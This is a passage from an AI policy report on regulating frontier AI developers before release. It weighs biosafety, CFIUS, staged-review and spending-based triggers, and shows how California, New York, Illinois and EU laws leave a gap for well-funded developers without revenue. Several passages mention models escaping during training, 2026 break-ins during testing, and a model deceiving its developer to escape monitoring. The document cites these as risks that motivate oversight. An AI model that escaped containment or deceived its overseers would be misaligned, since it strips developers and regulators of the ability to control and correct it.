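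Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, replies to this kind of objection by pointing to electricity, which also has countless uses and which governments regulate along with the appliances that use it. The example shows that a government can regulate a general technology. But engineers know how electricity starts fires, while Hadfield stresses that nobody can predict how AI models will behave once people use them widely.

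AI developers and pathogen projects are also more alike than they look. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a 2010 National Research Council report on whether officials could predict a pathogen's dangerous traits from its genes. It found that they would not be able to do so with enough certainty for regulation for many decades. But if the two are alike because reviewers can't predict either, the second premise of the argument from precedent becomes harder to believe.

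A more promising approach is to judge how a developer will contain a model whose abilities nobody knows yet. To register, a laboratory must submit plans for security, biosafety and responding to accidents, which are useful whatever the results of its experiments. A reviewer could similarly ask an AI developer how it keeps test machines offline and who would notice if one connected. Those questions are directly relevant to the break-ins of 2026. They would do little to stop a model that behaves perfectly in testing from later helping a customer build a weapon.

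Some training runs also have a narrower purpose than general training. If a developer trains a model on the genetic code of viruses, or rewards it for breaking into computers, reviewers know roughly what to look for.

#### A developer outside both systems

An AI company could have American founders, $2 billion from American investors and rented chips in Texas. If it took no federal research money, officials would have no grant to withhold. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), which tries to learn from past research oversight, identifies the same gap in many of the rules for biology.

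CFIUS has no case to review either, because no foreigner is buying anything. When Nvidia invests in SSI, for example, one American company is putting money into another.

Even if the imaginary company sold a stake to a Canadian fund, CFIUS would ask whether the fund might misuse the company's technology, rather than whether the company is careful. PYMNTS's *AI Expands the National Security Rulebook for Tech* explains that American security reviews have long treated foreign ownership as the main sign of risk. The committee could therefore fail a careful developer because of a suspicious investor, or easily pass a careless one whose foreign investor is trustworthy.

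LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* reaches a similar conclusion about the law. It sorts existing federal powers by how useful they might be against dangerous AI models, and puts CFIUS and the select agent programme in the "somewhat less promising" group. The more promising group includes conditions on federal funding, export controls and the Defense Production Act. Funding conditions could matter a good deal to a developer that wants government money, but one with billions from investors can do without it.

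The US government has found other leverage over domestic developers. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that the government forced two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The government used export controls, one of the powers LawAI rates more highly. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the official framework "voluntary" in name only.

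So the government does have some power over private American developers. But in June officials acted against models that already existed and that customers wanted to use. A company that has released nothing has no product for them to withdraw. Developers also can't easily plan around the new system. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government has not published the framework and that it is unclear which models it covers.

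Hadfield proposes a national register. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much compute and data they had used, what tests they had run and what dangers they knew of, but they would not have to meet any standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so officials could stop its use quickly by suspending the registration. This would reach a developer with no grants and no foreign investors. But the duty applies to developers that want to deploy a model in the country, and a developer that kept its models to itself would have no customers to check their registration.

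The select agent programme avoids that problem because it regulates possession. A private company needs a certificate before it may hold a listed pathogen, regardless of who paid for the work or whether the company plans to sell anything. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this a good precedent for licensing AI research, provided the licence covers only the riskiest models.

It is hard to decide what an AI developer would need permission to possess. A vial of Ebola is already dangerous, but 10,000 chips might be used to train a translation system. The closest equivalent to the vial is a finished set of weights, which doesn't exist until training is over. A licence to start large training runs would come early enough, but it would also cover many harmless projects.

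### What the precedents support

Even if the first three premises were true, the fourth might not follow, because a government might reduce the same risk more cheaply in another way. For biological weapons, it could screen orders for synthetic DNA. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter asking lawmakers to make such screening mandatory, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Screening could catch a dangerous order no matter which model had helped the customer. But it would do nothing about cyberattacks or a model that escapes during training.

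Not everyone who finds the comparison with biology useful wants to copy its review system. Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, argues in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) that the government allowed risky virus research without adequate safeguards and may be repeating the mistake with AI. But he rejects anything like the ban on funding. He instead proposes two measures that don't require officials to predict which developers are dangerous: mandatory reports of AI incidents, and extending the president's order on cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally.

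The precedents show that a government can demand information and precautions before a product exists, and that it can apply such rules to private companies. They provide very little support for letting officials stop an AI developer because of a forecast.

### A single verdict or staged review

Judging a developer only once, at the start, would rely on its inputs when they are least informative. An assessment of Inflection AI from June 2023 would have been out of date nine months later because the company had changed greatly. Making approvals nearly final, as CFIUS does, would be a bad policy for a developer whose computing power might grow tenfold in a year.

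Staged review starts with light duties and adds to them as a developer's compute or its models' capabilities grow. American chemical rules already work roughly like this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* explains that a company making a small quantity of a new substance purely for research must assess the health risks and warn anyone exposed. If it makes more, or uses the substance commercially, it normally has to notify the EPA.

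The same study proposes "tripwires" for AI, under which a developer has to act only when a test result or other trigger requires it. A team inside the company would test each advanced model before staff used it. An independent board would then decide whether staff could use the model, and if so, who could use it and for what. The proposal relies on companies to run this process themselves, but a government could attach legal duties to similar triggers. The table shows one way to do so.

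| Trigger | What the developer does | What the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| First large compute contract | Registers, names a responsible person and describes its security | Nothing, unless the developer fails to register |
| Plan for a run above a set size | Shows how it will isolate and monitor the model | Whether to add conditions |
| Tests find a dangerous capability | Limits who may use the model internally, and for what | Whether internal use may continue |
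| Plan to release the model | Gives outside auditors access | Whether the developer may release it, and to whom |

Most developers would not go beyond the first row. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends that organisations funding biological research start in a similar way. A rapid screen would let low-risk proposals through, leaving more time for the others.

A reviewer who waits for a second check before stopping a developer will let some harmful developers continue. Among 400 developers, the hypothetical screen flags 3 of the 4 harmful ones and about 40 harmless ones. Suppose that stopping a harmless developer costs $50 million and questioning any developer costs $500,000. Stopping every flagged developer would cost about $2 billion. Questioning them all and stopping only those that failed a second check of the same quality would cost about $220 million,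 but it would stop an average of 2.25 harmful developers instead of 3.

The harsher policy therefore costs about $2.3 billion for each extra harmful developer it stops. That is far less than the damage it prevents if each of those developers would otherwise cause a $100 billion disaster. Anyone who expects disasters on that scale and trusts the screen has a reasonable case for stopping companies early.

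The main reply is that a developer that passes the second check in a staged system stays under review, and the reviewer may have a model to test next time. The case for staging therefore depends on the later evidence arriving before the harm, which it may not. Experts at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) repeatedly warned that testing of the most advanced models lags behind the growth in their capabilities. The break-ins of 2026 happened during the kind of testing that is supposed to supply this evidence. The duty to isolate a model therefore has to begin before training, whatever anyone expects the model to be able to do.

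The triggers will also go out of date. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds imperfect but necessary and advise governments to plan from the start for changing them, including replacing the measure itself if needed.

Someone must also notice when a developer crosses a threshold. NIH set a sensible staged condition on the EcoHealth grant but was slow to notice that it lacked the report needed to enforce the condition. An AI regulator could avoid depending on the developer for at least one threshold by requiring cloud providers to report when a developer's chip use passes a set level.

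## Laws that place duties on developers before release

Three American states and the European Union have laws that place duties on some AI developers before they release a model. All four laws base their coverage on training compute, and the three American laws add a revenue test. A developer with a lot of computing power but no sales can therefore have very few obligations to officials.

### The case for regulating the company

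Lawmakers can attach duties to a model, to a use of AI or to a developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for making the developer the main target. Under entity-based regulation, rules apply to a company based on features such as its spending. Dean Ball later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

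They assume that nobody yet understands the risks of the most advanced AI very well, so regulation should, for now, mainly help the government and the public learn about those risks. A rule that applied only once a model had proved dangerous would start too late for that. It would also discourage developers from looking for danger, because a company could avoid coming under the law by not testing its model for deception.

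Ball and Ramakrishnan's second premise is that training compute is a poor trigger for legal duties and is getting worse. OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding, but probably used less than the 10^26 FLOP that many laws and bills have set as their threshold. Compute is also hard to define. Lawmakers must decide, for example, whether to count discarded training runs and, if a covered model invents a better design, whether the law also covers a small model built to that design. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could settle such questions, but different states might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

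Spending has similar problems, though. A company must decide which salaries, data centres and failed projects count as AI research. The paper's sample definition depends partly on whether the research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable AI, which could lead to long legal disputes.

Others would improve the model trigger instead of replacing it. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, and Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, want regularly updated definitions based on what models can do. These would target danger more directly than definitions based on compute or spending. But officials can't measure the abilities of a model that doesn't exist, so a developer might not know before training whether the rules would apply.

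Hadfield's proposed register also depends on models, but its purpose is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's. She and her co-authors suggested a starting threshold just above the largest model then available because the government's knowledge ended there. They did not claim that models became dangerous at that size.

The third premise is that some serious risks don't come from any one model. A thief could steal a secret training method, or managers could quietly abolish a committee meant to restrain them. A developer might also own one model that is very capable of acting on its own but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The two could be more dangerous together than either alone.

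The 2026 break-ins partly support this premise. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing partner was a procedural failure, but it would have mattered much less if the model had been bad at breaking into computers.

The premise is also a better argument for regulating a company's conduct than for using its spending to decide which companies to regulate. A law could impose company-wide duties on any developer that has trained one very large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could be a sensible intermediate step, and California has done roughly this.

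They object to rules based on how AI is used because users can't detect or correct deception that a model learned in training, and because such rules can apply very widely. For example, a 2025 Texas bill might have required an employer who advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advert.

Rules about how AI is used work better when a person is clearly responsible for the harm. Sexton's example is the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent and does not restrict the tools that make them. But such rules do little when a developer has no users, unless they cover the developer's own use of the model, for example to trade on financial markets.

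The last premise is that companies change more slowly than models. American law regulates banks largely as institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates drugs one at a time, because a drug already made doesn't usually become more dangerous when its maker runs into trouble. AI developers seem more like banks in this respect. The premise is less convincing for start-ups such as Inflection, which lost most of its staff less than nine months after announcing the world's largest AI cluster.

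### A trigger of $1 billion

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. The planned-spending test is the most useful part for early review, because it could cover a company in its first year, before it had a model or a customer.

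At $2 an hour per chip, $1 billion rents about 57,000 chips for a year. If SSI's tenfold expansion takes it to 10,000 chips, renting them would cost about $175 million a year, far below the $1 billion trigger, while 200,000 chips would cost about $3.5 billion. Outsiders can't tell which number of chips is closer, but a regulator could require the company to say.

The trigger can miss small, capable teams. It would have missed DeepSeek in 2023 if the company's spending was close to the $150 million its parent had paid for its larger machine. It would also miss Mirendil, which has raised only $200 million, and perhaps Z.ai, which matched the leaders' earlier cybersecurity ability within months.

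A threshold of $100 million would cover more of these companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a high threshold because it spares start-ups and lets officials, few of whom have technical expertise, concentrate on the largest developers.

They have a good answer to companies that might split their spending among subsidiaries to evade the rules. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few leading developers that evasion would be easy to spot. Neither point helps with a team that really is small. If dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the leaders, they admit, "we do not have any very good answer." A second set of rules might cover the smaller firms while there were few of them. Controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. They are more confident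 about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, and this seems right. A law can be worth having even if it misses some dangerous companies, as long as officials don't assume that every company it doesn't cover is safe.

### What the four laws require

A hypothetical company in Palo Alto has 200,000 rented chips, billions of dollars from investors and no revenue. It starts a 90-day training run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and plans to keep the model for its own use. The table shows how the four laws would apply to the company.

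| Law | Trigger | Main duties before release | Start date | What the imaginary company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A run above 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 | Reports of critical incidents, but no framework or internal-use reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | Reports of critical incidents, if the law reaches it at all |
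| Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Disclosure statement, then a framework and a yearly audit | 1 January 2027 for the statement, 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit | Reports of critical incidents, if the law reaches it at all |
| EU AI Act | A model above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission | 2 August 2025 | Probably nothing while it keeps the model to itself |

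#### California

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm ZwillGen. The imaginary company would become a "frontier developer" on the first day of its training run, because it intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP. To be a "large frontier developer", it and its affiliates would also need a combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

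Money from investors isn't normally revenue. The law doesn't define revenue, but even if interest on savings counted, the company would need about $12.5 billion in the bank earning 4% to reach the threshold. An investor's revenue would count only if the investor controlled the company or the two were under common control.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased model weights and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send summaries of any assessments of that internal risk to the state, normally every three months. These are the most useful duties for a developer that has not released anything, but none of them would apply to the imaginary company.

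The developer would still have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. It couldn't make seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or punish the employees responsible for managing such risks if they reported a serious danger to the authorities.

The definition of an incident is narrow, however. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have met any part of the definition.

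The law's civil penalty also applies only to large developers. If the imaginary company hid a reportable incident, the attorney general could not seek that penalty, but an employee it had punished for speaking up could sue.

California's legislators deliberately avoided burdening smaller companies, but acknowledged that these companies might one day pose catastrophic risks that needed further legislation. Revenue is a convenient test of size because it appears in a company's accounts and gives some idea of whether the company can afford to comply, but the imaginary company is small only by this measure.

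By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, including whether "large frontier developer" should be updated to describe "well-resourced" developers. It must consider how easily a developer can tell before training whether the law will cover it, and how easily outsiders can check. A company can have billions of dollars and no revenue, which is a good reason to recommend a change, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

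#### New York

The first version of New York's act would have left a much smaller gap. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The imaginary company would have qualified without selling anything, though perhaps only after its first large training run.

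The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also dropped the first version's coverage of distilled models. The amendment makes it easier for a company to comply in both states, but it removed the only American trigger that would have applied to a rich developer without customers.

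From January 2027, the revised text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in New York. The statement names the developer, its main owners and people whom officials can contact. Although the duty applies before training, officials learn from it who is building a model and almost nothing about how carefully. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. A company renting 200,000 chips at $2 an hour each spends $1,000 on computing every nine seconds.

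New York's law requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. But it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that trained its model elsewhere and used it only in Palo Alto would probably have no duties under the New York law.

#### Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent yearly audits of large AI developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer and must see the unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

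The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for the safety framework, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass. ARI argues that none of the existing AI laws and proposals it reviewed requires safety practices to be adequate.

The audit duty would also start late for the imaginary company. Suppose it begins selling its model in January 2027 and earns $5 billion that year. Because the law classifies companies by the previous year's revenue, the company would become "large" on 1 January 2028, and the audit duty would begin 90 days later, at the end of March. By then the company would have been selling the model for almost 15 months.

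#### The European Union

The European threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers set aside chips in advance, so they can often know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The imaginary run is 40 times the threshold, and the company would know before training began that it would pass.

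A provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, as Maldonado notes. According to Sexton, the Commission can also designate a less compute-intensive model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

However, Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. This exemption is hard to reconcile with a duty to notify during training. The two are most consistent if the duty applies to developers that intend to sell their models in Europe. The imaginary company has no such plan, so it would probably not have to notify the Commission. Using the model internally in Europe might change that, because the Act counts a provider's own use there as putting a system into service, but the company works in California.

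The exemption is sensibly meant to let researchers experiment without meeting rules written for products, but it suits a university laboratory much better than a company with 200,000 chips.

#### How many companies are in the gap

At the prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume, a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $120 million to $560 million. Few companies without revenue can afford one, though SSI clearly can, and Recursive and Discovery Loop might be able to. Closing the gap would therefore place new duties on very few developers, but they are among the best-funded start-ups in the field.

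### Federal access and federal proposals

The United States has no federal law that places duties on AI developers before release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Conner reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but critics think it creates one in practice.

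Thirty days before release is late in the life of a model. For example, a developer might finish training in March, let its staff use the model from April and plan to release it on 1 December. Officials would first see it at the beginning of November, after seven months of internal use. If the developer never released the model, the 30-day period would never start.

The arrangement does have advantages. It didn't have to wait for Congress, and it gives officials a finished model to test.

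A bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would require large developers to hire private auditors that the federal government licenses and oversees, according to DLA Piper (2026). Maldonado reports that the draft defines a frontier model the same way California does. If it also copies California's revenue test, it will have the same gap.

ARI would have the government itself examine every covered developer "from the outset", because no healthy market in private auditors exists yet. A permanent team would inspect safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, while other officials tested the models. They would check whether each developer was following its safety framework and whether the framework met federal minimum standards. Private auditors might later help check that developers were following their frameworks, but the government would always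 judge whether the frameworks met the standards. In an emergency, officials could halt development for 72 hours and ask a court to extend the order.

ARI's plan has no revenue test and covers internal use. It would apply to the imaginary company once it had started its training run and spent $100 million on training within a year. At $9.6 million a day for chips, the company would reach that amount in about 11 days. So "from the outset" means from about the start of a very large training run, much earlier than 30 days before release but well after the company's founding and first chip contract.

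Critics worry that compute thresholds will soon cover too many models. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and calls the cost of regulating harmless ones a "compliance tax". One company can release many models, so the number of regulated developers should grow more slowly than the number of models. Sexton wants strict federal safety rules but warns that punitive oversight would drive innovation abroad and slow the government's learning. Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

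ARI's plan addresses some of this. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule, and the system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. States could still pass stricter laws, so developers might continue to face different rules in different places.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger and ARI's would miss different companies. A developer that spends $400 million a year, mostly on one run above 10^26 FLOP, would fall under ARI's plan but not under a $1 billion spending trigger. One that plans to spend $1.5 billion on thousands of small experiments would meet only the spending trigger. A law that applied to any developer meeting either test would cover both companies, even if they had sold nothing.
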